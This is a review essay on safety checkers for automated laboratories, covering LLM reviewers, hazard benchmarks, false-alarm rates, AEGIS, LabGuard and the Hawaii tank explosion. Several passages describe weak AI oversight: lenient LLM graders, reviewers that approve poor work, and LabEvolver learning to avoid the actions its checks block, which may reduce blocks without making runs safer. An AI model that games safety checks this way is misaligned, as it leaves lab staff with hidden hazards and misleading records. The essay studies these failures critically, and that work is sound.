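*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* gives some evidence of how language models perform as checkers. Seven models translated 30 sets of instructions for ELISA, a common antibody-based laboratory test, into a structured form that fixed rules turned into robot commands. Three models, possibly including some of those seven, took turns as reviewer and could send a translation back with comments, for up to three attempts in all. Experts had prepared the correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy without relying on the reviewer's opinion.

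Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only reviewer that helped, raising the accuracy of two mid-sized translators from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy hardly changed with GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the reviewer, because both approved translations too readily. This included cases where GPT-5 reviewed Llama models and the reverse, so using a model from a different company was not enough. The study's explanation is that the reviewer has to be good at finding fault.

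The study also suggests that using different models helps because they have different error patterns, but it did not test this directly. Claude reviewed only translations by other companies' models, so its success could come from skill, independence or both. Separating these explanations would require having Claude review its own translations and counting the errors that each pair of models shared.

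Even the best reviewer, Claude, passed some very poor translations. It passed about 40% of those by GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest translator, whose average accuracy after Claude's corrections was about 0.13. If that average covers all 30 protocols, the translations that passed were at most about a third correct on average.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score the scientific quality of drafts it had written. To rule out bias, they had two other models score the same drafts, and all three ranked the versions of BioProAgent in much the same order. That makes a simple bias towards its own drafts less likely, but the models would also agree if they had all learned the same mistaken idea about good laboratory practice.

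A reviewer that works in a different way is more likely to be independent. For example, a rule engine that looks up a centrifuge's limit in a table will not repeat a language model's misreading of a sentence, though the table can contain a wrong number.

### What models know about hazards

A reviewer also has to recognise danger, and models seem to share some weaknesses in doing this. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 described scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% when listing the hazards in a scenario. The models are now old, so these scores are best treated as historical.

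In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o warned about fire several times, in different words, but did not mention burns from hot containers or the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues found that other models also concentrated on one dramatic hazard. Even the best models were weaker on radiation, physical hazards, equipment and electricity than on other topics. If a protocol's writer and reviewer share such a gap, the review will not correct it.

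Two other findings matter for designing a checker. First, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored best on listing hazards, mainly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues asked every model for the same number of hazards, it no longer beat the larger GPT-4o. A checker can improve its recall just by warning about more things. Second, adding retrieved safety documents to the prompt lowered the scores of most models, including the strongest. Zhou and colleagues suspect that general guidance distracted the models from the details of the question. Better retrieval might avoid this, but the result is a reason to test a checker both with and without retrieved documents.

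Newer models do better in some respects. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, gave models photographs from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, with 164 tasks to plan. Some tasks were harmless. In the more dangerous ones, the right response was to stop and alert a person or to refuse. The open-ended score in this table combines spotting hazards, explaining them and planning safely:

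| | Multiple choice | Open-ended score | Severe hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest open-ended score of any model in the main results, 12 points above GPT-4o, but it underestimated severe hazards slightly more often than GPT-4o did. General improvements in models do not seem to reduce these underestimates automatically. All of these models have been followed by newer ones since Sun and colleagues ran the test in early 2026, so current models may well do better.

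The models' difficulty was partly visual. They gave little attention to transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory. A checker that reads only the protocol avoids this problem, but it cannot detect a misplaced beaker.

Sun and colleagues also found that a language model scored plans leniently. GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans an average score of 86.6, close to the 88.4 it gave people's plans. But only 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts' reference plans, compared with 85.4% of people's. A plan can differ from the reference and still be safe, so the true gap may be smaller, although people were equally free to differ from the reference and rarely did.

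Researchers already use these models to plan experiments. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10% said they regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. The survey covers one university and was done when no model in the benchmark could name 70% of the hazards in a scenario.

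## False alarms and what they cost

Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 protocols, of which 10 are hazardous, using a checker that catches 95% of the hazardous protocols and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The checker will flag about 59 protocols, about 50 of them harmless.

A protocol picked at random has a 1% chance of being hazardous. That chance rises to 16% if the checker flags it and falls to about 0.05% if the checker passes it. The laboratory therefore has good reason to look at the 59 flagged protocols again, but discarding them all would lose about five harmless protocols for every hazardous one.

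### Why rare faults make most flags wrong

The share of flags that are correct is

```
precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)
```

where *p* is the share of protocols that are hazardous, *r* is the checker's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless protocols that it flags. This table keeps *r* at 95% and *f* at 5% and changes only *p*:

| Hazardous protocols per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
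|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |

Better recall would hardly help, because even catching all 10 hazardous protocols in the third row would raise the checker's precision only to 17%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings.

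Researchers tend to test checkers on collections where faults are common, which makes precision look better than it would be in daily use. About half of the protocols in BioPRM's test were faulty, and 89% of its flags were correct. If only 1% had been faulty, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 8% of its flags would have been correct.

### AEGIS and its 22 rules

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms in unusual detail. It describes a two-layer checker from Argonne National Laboratory for the OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves liquids between small wells. The first layer checks the robot's Python code before the run, and the second monitors the pipette through a webcam.

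The first layer has 22 rules about particular kinds of assay. One requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the "no-template control" in PCR. This control is a well that should contain no sample DNA, so if DNA multiplies there, the experiment is contaminated. A program that reuses the tip will run without errors, but the tip can carry DNA into the control and make it useless. Another rule requires the robot to dispense the reference solutions for a protein assay from weakest to strongest, so that leftover liquid affects the next solution less.

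A language model receives the rules, a guide to the robot's commands and the code. In one response, it identifies the kind of assay, goes through the rules, lists the wells that any violation affects and gives a verdict. Setty and colleagues tested this on 24 programs. They took 11 from the tutorials and protocol library of Opentrons, the robot's manufacturer, and labelled these as correct. Each of the other 13 had one planted error.

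All five models caught all 13 planted errors, with or without the rules. The difference was in the false alarms:

| Model | False alarms with the rules | False alarms without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 |

Without the rules, GPT-4o flagged 10 of the 11 programs labelled correct. (The table shows 8 because two of those labels turned out to be wrong.) It also flagged all 13 programs with planted errors, for a total of 23 out of 24, so its perfect recall is very weak evidence that it can tell faulty programs from correct ones.

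The rules alone were not enough, however. When Setty and colleagues replaced the language model with software that matched patterns in the code, the software missed five errors. Finding four of them required following the program's logic, such as a loop that reuses a tip because of a default setting. Judging by its overall score, the software also raised two false alarms.

All five models have newer successors, which may depend less on the rules. Price made little difference even among these older models. Nemotron, whose weights are openly available, did as well as the best commercial models. It took about 57 seconds per program on a free service, compared with 6 seconds for GPT-4o, but that wait is short next to a run of several hours.

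### When the label is wrong

The two mislabelled programs were official tutorials for serial dilution, in which the robot makes a series of weaker and weaker solutions. Both contained an error in how they reused a pipette tip, and all five models flagged both programs when given the rules. Under the original labels, these correct flags would have counted as false alarms, and the best models would have had three false alarms each instead of one. Setty and colleagues calculated scores with both the original and the corrected labels.

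An apparent false alarm can be an error in the reference labels. This could happen in any test that assumes published procedures are sound. BioPRM flagged 126 protocols labeled sound, and some of them may contain mistakes that nobody had noticed.

Correcting labels can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. If a laboratory re-examines only the programs where the checker's result differs from the original label, it may discover that some false alarms were correct flags, but it will not find faults that both the checker and the original labels missed. To look for those, it would also need to re-examine some of the programs that the checker passed.

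After the correction, only nine programs in the AEGIS test were free of known errors. The best models wrongly flagged one of the nine, or 11%, about twice the false-alarm rate in the illustration. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 48%. Of these models' 16 flags, 15 were correct, but 15 of the 24 programs tested were faulty. If only 1% of programs were faulty, an 11% false-alarm rate would make about 92% of flags wrong, even if the checker never missed a fault.

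Claude Opus 4's one remaining false alarm was for a program that used separate commands to pick up and discard a tip for every transfer. The model flagged this unusual code as potentially unsafe, even though each transfer got a fresh tip.

### Failures that the code does not contain

The second layer of AEGIS looks for physical failures, such as a missing tip, an air bubble in the pipette or liquid that stays in the tip instead of going into the well. A checker that reads only the code cannot find these failures, because it gives the same result for every run of a program, and a bubble may form in one run but not another.

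The robot's own log does not help either. Some liquid-handling robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 measure the pressure inside the pipette, but the OT-2 does not. AEGIS instead takes four webcam images of each well, from when the pipette draws up the liquid until after it dispenses it. Software crops each image to the tip and compares the set with a statistical model of normal wells. The model can closely reconstruct images like those it was built from, so a poor reconstruction suggests something went wrong.

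On plates the model had not seen, this scorer caught 23 of 36 planted failures (64%) but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells (60%). It caught five of six cases in which the pipette dispensed nothing, but only one of six air bubbles. Setty and colleagues report a precision of 79%, but flagging wells at random would have given about the same, because 78% of these wells were failures.

The scores were more informative than this suggests. A randomly chosen failed well would score higher than a randomly chosen normal well about 80% of the time. But choosing the cut-off for a new plate was difficult, because lighting and camera position change the scores. The scores for normal wells roughly doubled between two sessions.

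In AEGIS, this scorer therefore never pauses the robot itself. It sends suspicious wells to Claude Opus 4.7, which checks the images and decides whether to pause. In live tests on dyed liquids, the combination caught 3 of 5 partial dispenses with red dye and 3 of 5 with yellow. Sending every well to Claude caught all 10, but raised the estimated cost for a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33. It did not improve detection of an empty pipette, where catches fell from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5, because an empty tip looks normal after dispensing.

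With water, the combination caught none of the five partial dispenses, and sending every well to Claude caught only one. Clear water in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. The scorer had flagged 8 of 12 water failures in the earlier test, but it also flagged nearly as large a share of normal wells. The only false pause in the live tests also involved water, when Claude reported a failure in a normal well. This is a serious limit because many laboratory liquids are as colourless as water.

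A camera that checks the robot's deck before a run can also raise false alarms. Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026), in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, pointed a webcam at a correctly prepared deck and had software compare each position with the protocol. The software was right in 95.8% of 406 judgments, but it mistook one metal block for a similar one in 15 of the 29 images, so more than half of the images produced at least one false warning. The system only advises the operator, so it cannot halt a good run by mistake, but a bad run can still go ahead if the operator overlooks the warning.

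### Halted runs

Mobile robots that carry samples between instruments can work for days with few interruptions. A false alarm takes away some of that advantage, because a person has to come and confirm that nothing is wrong. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for a robot at the University of Liverpool that drives between stations and handles racks of vials.

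The system combines a gas sensor with two image models. One model flags scenes that look hazardous, and the other classifies the hazard. The robot can then continue, stop until a second check clears it, or stop and wait for a person. In 54 preliminary runs, a sensor or model used alone mostly failed by missing hazards, such as a spill hidden under paper. Combinations of two missed fewer hazards but stopped the robot when it could safely have continued. The full combination missed no hazards and caused no unnecessary stops.

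The gas sensor shows why it is hard to avoid both false alarms and missed detections with one instrument. Veeramani and colleagues set its threshold at the average reading from sealed vials of three solvents, and readings from exposed isopropanol often fell below it. A lower threshold would have caught more of the exposed isopropanol but also flagged more sealed vials.

The full system then completed 60 runs, 30 with hazards and 30 without, and made no mistakes. This is a good result, but a system with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could also complete 30 harmless runs without a false alarm. Veeramani and colleagues also arranged the hazards themselves and trained the models for these particular tasks.

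Their timings give a rough idea of how long a stop delays the work. Picking up a rack took an average of 151 seconds with no hazard, 387 with an object in the way and 494 with a spill, including the wait for a person to reply. A false alarm that called for a person would presumably cause a similar delay of four to six minutes, and a much longer one at night. Even with no hazard, checking added 8% to the time for the driving task, 15% to picking up a rack and 57% to putting one down.

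Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out how many needless stops a monitor can afford. They simulated robot arms doing tabletop tasks. If a monitor stops a failing attempt early, it saves time, but if it stops an attempt that would have succeeded, it wastes a reset and another attempt. In simplified form, the monitor is worth having only if its false-alarm rate is below

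```
f* = p / (1 − p) × S / C
```

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *S* is the average saving per failed attempt and *C* is the extra cost of a false alarm. In one of the main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. A perfect detector that recognised every failing attempt at the first step would save the equivalent of about 0.23 resets per failure, while each false alarm would cost about 1.24. The limit is then about 3%.

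A real monitor in the same test detected 88% of failures, but so late that its false-alarm limit was only 1%. It stopped 7.25% of the successful attempts, well above that limit. In the two main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. But one saved time in some tests where failures were more common, including one where 34% of attempts failed.

This calculation includes only time and resets. Every failed attempt in the simulations ran out of time, and nothing broke. If a missed failure could injure someone, *S* would be much larger, and a far higher false-alarm rate could be worth accepting.

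### Stops that create a hazard

The calculation also leaves out the harm that stopping can cause in a laboratory, such as when an arm is left holding a volatile substance. For such cases, Wattoo and colleagues suggest putting the equipment into a fail-safe state instead of just stopping it.

In the invented solubility program, a false alarm during step 4 could leave the open vial of ethanol on the hotplate. Pausing the script might not switch off the heater. The ethanol would keep evaporating, releasing flammable vapour and spoiling the solubility measurement.

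Waiting for a better moment to stop can also let contamination spread. AEGIS takes about 9.5 seconds to detect a failure and request a pause, and the robot then stops only when it reaches a suitable point in the protocol. In the live tests, the whole process took about 13 seconds. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the robot may contaminate the next well before it stops.

Stopping may therefore not be the best response to an alarm. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues kept the alarms the same but had the simulated arm release its object, back away and try again instead of stopping, the monitors' extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. Even so, no monitor clearly became worth using in the main tests.

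### People who stop listening

If a checker raises too many false alarms, people may start to ignore it or switch it off. Wattoo and colleagues mention this problem, called alarm fatigue, as a reason to value RABIT's lack of false alarms in testing.

Wattoo and colleagues found an example of the problem at the Berlinguette Lab, the second laboratory they visited at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. The staff were worried about the safety of both people and expensive equipment. They had once used sensors for protection but had given them up because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. The unused sensors detected no hazards, so their recall was now zero, and the staff still wanted additional safety measures. Wattoo and colleagues do not describe the sensors or say how often they went off, so their account doesn't show whether giving them up was a mistake.

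Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a real one, as happened at a DuPont chemical plant in Belle, West Virginia. In January 2010, a safety disc on a reactor burst, which released methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas, and set off an alarm. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *News Conference Statements* (2011), the alarm had gone off falsely so often that operators thought they could safely ignore it. The leak continued for five days and released about 900 kg of gas.

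AIChE's *Don’t ignore safety alarms* (2017), a bulletin for plant workers, adds that the company had upgraded the device, but the operators did not know. Their distrust was reasonable for the old alarm, but they carried it over to the new one. A laboratory that replaces a noisy checker with a better one could have the same problem unless it tells people what has changed.

Experiments on alarm fatigue have had less consistent results. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people each judged 50 simulated computer-security alarms. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false. In the other, 86% were false, close to the 84% in the illustration of 1,000 protocols. The group with more false alarms typically took 40% longer, and only a third of the alarms they passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% in the other group. But the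 typical participant in both groups recognised about 85% of the real alarms.

The average was lower in the second group (69% versus 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The sessions also lasted only about an hour, and the participants' only task was to judge alarms. The operators at Belle had other work to do and much longer experience with their alarm.

Studies of drivers disagree as well. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to warnings, and others in which false alarms made little difference. Alarm fatigue is therefore a risk, but false alarms don't always cause it.

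People can also reduce a checker's alarms by adding exceptions to its rules. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, found that maintainers of a collection of cybersecurity rules added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and that an estimated 87% of the exceptions were still in force after three years.

### Is over-flagging the safe way to be wrong?

Setty and colleagues describe the first layer's remaining errors as harmless. The layer sometimes flags correct code but never missed a real bug in the test, which they call "the safe way for a safety checker to be wrong". *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes this as the fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses. Wiczorek and Meyer say this is why false alarms are so common in safety-related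 work.

The claim is reasonable for a check before the run, when no robot is moving and no vial is on a hotplate. A false alarm then takes up little more than the time needed to review it, and AEGIS helps the reviewer by naming the rule and the wells concerned. If each review took 15 minutes, many laboratories would accept spending about 15 hours on the 59 flags in the illustration to uncover nine or ten hazards among 1,000 protocols.

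It depends, however, on people continuing to review the flags properly. Suppose a second, quieter checker catches 80% of hazardous protocols but wrongly flags 1% of the others. For the same 1,000 protocols, it would raise about 18 flags, 8 of them correct. If the staff acted on all its correct flags, they would have to act on at least 84% of the noisier checker's correct flags for the noisier one to prevent more accidents. They might well do so, but they would have to find those flags among 50 false alarms instead of 10.

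The claim also depends on the checker missing nothing, and a perfect score on 13 planted bugs is weak evidence of that. The claim would be even weaker if an AI agent used the flags to revise a protocol until it passed, because a false alarm could then lead the agent to introduce a real fault.

The claim is much harder to defend during a run, and the design of AEGIS's second layer conflicts with it. Setty and colleagues barred the camera scorer from pausing the robot because it would otherwise halt working runs over unusual but valid wells. They accepted that the second stage might wrongly clear some real failures, which it did in the live tests.

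Feedback may help people use a noisy checker well. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students sorted simulated products with the help of an alarm system. Students whose system was better than they were at spotting faults relied on it too little. When they learned after each decision whether they had been right, they relied on it more and performed better. A laboratory could give similar feedback by recording what each review found and showing the results to the people who respond to the flags.

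## Why rare hazards escape both rules and data

Staff notice false alarms because they have to respond to them, but they may not notice a miss for years if the faulty step happens to do no harm. A laboratory therefore usually knows less about its checker's misses than about its false alarms. Rare hazards are the hardest to learn about. Each kind may be very unlikely, but there are many kinds, and their combined risk, known as long-tail risk, can be considerable.

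### Three reasons for a miss

Sometimes a checker misses a hazard because nobody wrote a rule for it. For example, none of RABIT's 15 rules forbids heating a capped vial. Adding such a rule is easy once somebody thinks of it.

A learned checker doesn't need a rule for a hazard, but it does need examples. If a hazard appears in one of every 10,000 protocols, a training set the size of BioPRM's (22,423 protocols) would contain about two examples of it. Developers can insert more, but only for hazards they have already thought of, so they face much the same problem as people who write rules.

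Other hazards arise only when steps that are each acceptable on their own are combined. LabCompiler breaks protocols down into 26 standard types of action. A few chemists could review all 676 ordered pairs of these in a week or two. But there are about 309 million possible sequences of six actions, the length of the invented solubility program, even without counting differences in materials, amounts or temperatures.

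Most of those sequences are harmless or make no sense, and a checker doesn't need a rule for each one. A single rule that no heater may start while it holds a sealed container covers every sequence that leads to that situation. But the checker has to track which containers are sealed, and it will miss combinations that depend on something it does not track.

These reasons can overlap, but they call for different remedies. Collecting more examples, for instance, will not fix a checker that has no record of which vials are capped. Few published tests show why a checker missed a hazard, but *LabGuard* does.

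### What LabGuard could not express

*LabGuard* describes a system that turns each safety rule written in ordinary language into a guard, a small program that tests a robot's actions just before they happen. A trained language model translates each rule by filling in six fields: the type of hazard, the substances, the condition to test, the actions the rule applies to, the severity and the response.

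One rule prohibits mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. The resulting guard applies to pouring, transferring and mixing. It looks up what the destination container already holds and blocks the action if the two substances would mix. The language model is not used while the experiment runs.

The developers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, standard hazard statements, reference works and experts, then reworded them to make 812 training examples. They tested the guards on 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe. To separate translation errors from other problems, they also built guards from people's own annotations of the rules, which count as perfect translations:

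| Source of the guards | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 54 | 4 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Simple pattern matching | 34 | 9 |

Every version of the system missed the same 16 unsafe scenarios, even the one with perfect translations. Detecting them required kinds of guard that the system did not have, such as one that tracks the heat a reaction gives off. The trained model missed another 13 because it translated rules wrongly, so a better language model could fix at most 13 of its 29 misses.

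Another test suggests that language was not the main obstacle. When the developers withheld a whole source of rules from training, the model became much worse at writing the exact condition to test, but the share of unsafe scenarios it caught hardly changed, falling from 58.6% to 58.2%. The developers say this is because the model mainly needs to recognise when a rule applies, and can then rely mostly on ready-made checks.

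The developers wrote the scenarios, so all 70 hazards are ones somebody had thought of. The figure of 16 out of 70 therefore does not show how many hazards in a real laboratory would fall outside the system.

The paper's main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated runs. Both figures come from runs with guards, so the drop does not measure the effect of adding them. The higher figure is for a language model without special training as the translator, and the lower one is for the finished system. Simple pattern matching produced unsafe events in 34.2% of runs, so the model without special training was a weak starting point. The guard software also logged the unsafe events, so it would have missed any hazard that no guard covered.

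Another test did compare runs with and without guards, using a pouring task designed to go wrong. The full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. Here too, software counted the violations by replaying each attempt through the system's own checks. All of these tests were simulated, and according to the paper, they do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

### What a clean record is worth

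A checker with no known misses may simply not have had enough tests. The language models in AEGIS caught all 13 planted bugs. If a checker misses a share *p* of bugs like these, its chance of catching all 13 is (1 − *p*)¹³. That chance falls to 5% when

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21
```

At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 13 bugs is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 21%.

A simpler rule works for more than 30 trials. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

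The same rule applies to accidents during runs that a checker has approved. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these runs injures someone, a laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without an injury. The laboratory that tested GPT-5's designs ran 480 plates in six months, and at that pace 30,000 runs would take 31 years. If one injury occurred, the laboratory would need about 47,000 runs in total. Even 1 in 10,000 is not a strict target, since at the same pace it would allow an injury about every ten years.

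Aviation has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies of the system continuously would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

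Testing a checker is much quicker than running experiments. GPT-4o took six seconds per program in the AEGIS test, and at that speed a model could check 30,000 programs in 50 hours. But somebody would have to establish the right answer for each program, and the test would include only faults that people already knew to look for, as with LabGuard's scenarios.

The 95% limit can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores what people already knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine earlier knowledge with new results, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose tests of similar checkers suggest a miss rate of about 2%, and the laboratory gives this as much weight as 50 tests of its own. A standard calculation then puts the upper limit at 5.9% before the test on the 13 bugs and 4.7% after it.

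This reasoning is sensible, and 4.7% may well be closer to the truth than 21%. But nearly all of the reassurance comes from the earlier knowledge, which is least reliable for a kind of experiment that nobody has tried.

### Why new protocols are different

All of these calculations assume that the test runs are representative of future runs. Butler and Finelli make a similar assumption, that every input is equally likely to cause a failure, and note that the problem becomes even harder without it.

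A self-driving laboratory breaks this assumption by design, since its software often chooses an experiment because it differs from earlier ones. The runs within a campaign can also be very alike. The 480 plates were all attempts to make protein in much the same way. Their record provides a good deal of evidence about the next such plate but very little about the first experiment with a new solvent.

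Suppose a laboratory completes 30,000 clean runs with watery solutions, then starts to use a new solvent in 1% of its runs. If 2% of the runs with that solvent are dangerous, the overall rate of dangerous runs is 1 in 5,000, twice the rate the laboratory thought it had ruled out. The original calculation was correct, but all the evidence behind it came from watery solutions.

### The explosion in Hawaii

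On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded in a laboratory at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. The university asked outside experts to investigate. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) describes a series of changes, each made for an understandable reason.

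The laboratory grew bacteria that feed on these three gases and produce a raw material for bioplastics. The gases came from separate cylinders and mixed only briefly on their way to the bacteria. Any surplus left through a fume hood, which wasted gas, so the researcher's task was to develop a closed system. An early plan kept the oxygen in a separate line. The team later decided to premix all three gases in a 50-litre tank to simplify the supply.

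From early February, the researcher filled the tank 11 times. After the eleventh fill, she reached over to switch off the pressure gauge and the tank exploded.

A simple checker would probably have passed the procedure. The tank had a certified pressure limit, and the team stayed well below it. The researcher had tested the tank for leaks, and a technician had replaced the faulty seals. Inspectors did not question the tank during a safety inspection in January, because their checklist mostly covered areas such as chemical storage, fume hoods and training records.

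The ten earlier fills had also gone well, but the team had varied the mixture, and the eleventh fill had the highest pressure. Even ten identical fills without an explosion would be compatible with a 26% chance of an explosion on each fill.

The investigators concluded that static electricity had probably ignited the gas when the researcher touched the gauge's metal casing. The Honolulu Fire Department had blamed a spark from the gauge's electronics, but the investigators could not reproduce one in an identical gauge. They emphasised that such a mixture can ignite in many ways and that nobody should store it.

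### What a checker would have needed to know

Nearly all of the relevant information existed before the explosion:

| Fact | Where the information was |
|---|---|
| The gas mixture could explode | The research team knew that it was hazardous |
| The tank was for dry air only | The manufacturer's instructions |
| People got electric shocks from the tank, which was not grounded | The researcher had told her supervisor weeks earlier |
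| The same kind of mixture had ignited in a smaller vessel the day before | The researcher had told her supervisor and a colleague |

None of this would appear in a program that opens a valve and closes it at a set pressure, and nobody had connected these facts. The technician who replaced the seals told investigators that he had assumed the tank would hold only air. He would have refused to work on it if he had known about the hydrogen. Five months before the accident, the researcher had asked in notes to her supervisor about explosion limits and whether mixtures that were safe on a small scale would be safe to scale up, but the investigators found no reply.

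The clearest warning was an ignition the day before. The researcher heard a cracking sound as she pressed the button on a similar gauge, and found singed dishes inside the vessel. Her supervisor told her not to use that vessel again, but work with the larger tank continued. A checker could have linked the ignition to the larger tank only if someone had entered the ignition in its records and the checker had a rule about equipment with the same gas and a similar gauge.

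A rule against mixing hydrogen with oxygen would have flagged the tank. But it would also have flagged the laboratory's usual procedure, which had combined the same gases since 2013, and the researchers might well have already overridden the rule. To tell the two procedures apart, the checker would have needed data on how much of the mixture the equipment held and for how long. BioScript's table does not account for quantity, so it could not have distinguished them.

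A checker could have enforced the investigators' advice not to store the mixture as a rule, if it kept a record of what the tank contained. The rule would have prevented the accident whichever explanation of the spark is right. The hazard was therefore known to science, but the university's checklist did not include the rule.

A checker trained on data might have had the same gap. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety notes that researchers often base experiments on published papers that do not discuss the hazards, and a model trained on those papers would learn little about them.

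This reconstruction has the benefit of hindsight. Before the explosion, these facts were among thousands about the laboratory, most of which did not matter. People also filled the tank by hand, although an automatic system fed the gas to the bacteria and ran unattended at night. Automating the filling as well could have prevented the injury by removing the person beside the tank, but it would not have made the mixture safer.

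### Who keeps a record of accidents

A checker's developers can learn from accidents like this only if somebody publishes them. Several public collections cover ordinary laboratories. CAS's *Safety in numbers* describes the Chemical Safety Library, where chemists can submit dangerous reactions and near misses. The library's new version had attracted more than 8,000 users from 96 countries. *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, points to a database of infections caught in laboratories and a memorial list of laboratory accidents. It also publishes the university's own near misses, including a machine failure.

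These collections are voluntary or specialised. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) reproduces a recommendation that four US organisations set up a central, anonymous system for reporting incidents and near misses in academic laboratories.

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures that already held more than 1,000 reports. McGregor argues that aviation became safer by recording its failures, whereas companies that build AI systems keep repeating each other's mistakes.

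There appears to be no public register of accidents specifically for automated laboratories. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) discusses potential accidents "from near-misses to catastrophic failures", but that does not replace a record of actual ones. If a language model wrote a protocol that damaged a robot, the report might belong in a chemical database, an AI database or the robot manufacturer's private files. Someone looking for a pattern would need to search all three, but would not have access to the manufacturer's files.

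Automated laboratories could keep unusually good records, because software already handles every command. The design in *Safe-SDL* logs each operation it aborts and the events leading up to it. Such a log would capture many near misses that a busy person would never write up, but it would omit the hazards that the system failed to detect, which its developers most need to know about. A register would also need to record the number of runs, because ten accidents in 1,000 runs would require a very different response from ten in a million.

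### Adding a rule after each accident

Developers can extend a checker whenever it misses something. For example, LabGuard's developers could add a guard that tracks the heat of reactions, which might catch some of the 16 scenarios that every version missed.

An advantage of software is that a rule in a shared checker would apply to the next run in every laboratory that installed the update, whether or not anyone there had read the accident report. According to the UC Center for Laboratory Safety, the main lessons of an earlier explosion at Texas Tech University applied directly to the later accident in Hawaii. Those lessons were already public, but the second accident still happened.

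Some systems would do part of this work automatically. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* proposes feeding scientists' corrections back into the archive that trains the system. *LabEvolver* describes a robot that draws lessons from each finished run, including which actions its safety checks blocked and how to avoid them. In a test where three language models took turns adjusting the acidity of a solution, the average number of blocked actions per run fell from 6 to 0.67 with these lessons. Most of the improvement came from one model, whose blocked actions fell from 15 to 2.

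When fewer actions are blocked, the models are proposing fewer actions that the existing checks forbid, but the checks may be missing just as many hazards as before. A hazardous action that passes the checks leaves no blocked proposal to learn from. The LabEvolver paper acknowledges that the system's reliance on human-designed safety rules may limit how well it adapts to "novel failure modes".

The robot also gradually forgets lessons that it does not reuse in successful runs. This keeps its memory small, but a lesson about a rare hazard may go unused for a long time. Unless safety lessons are exempt, the robot could forget the ones it needs for rare hazards.

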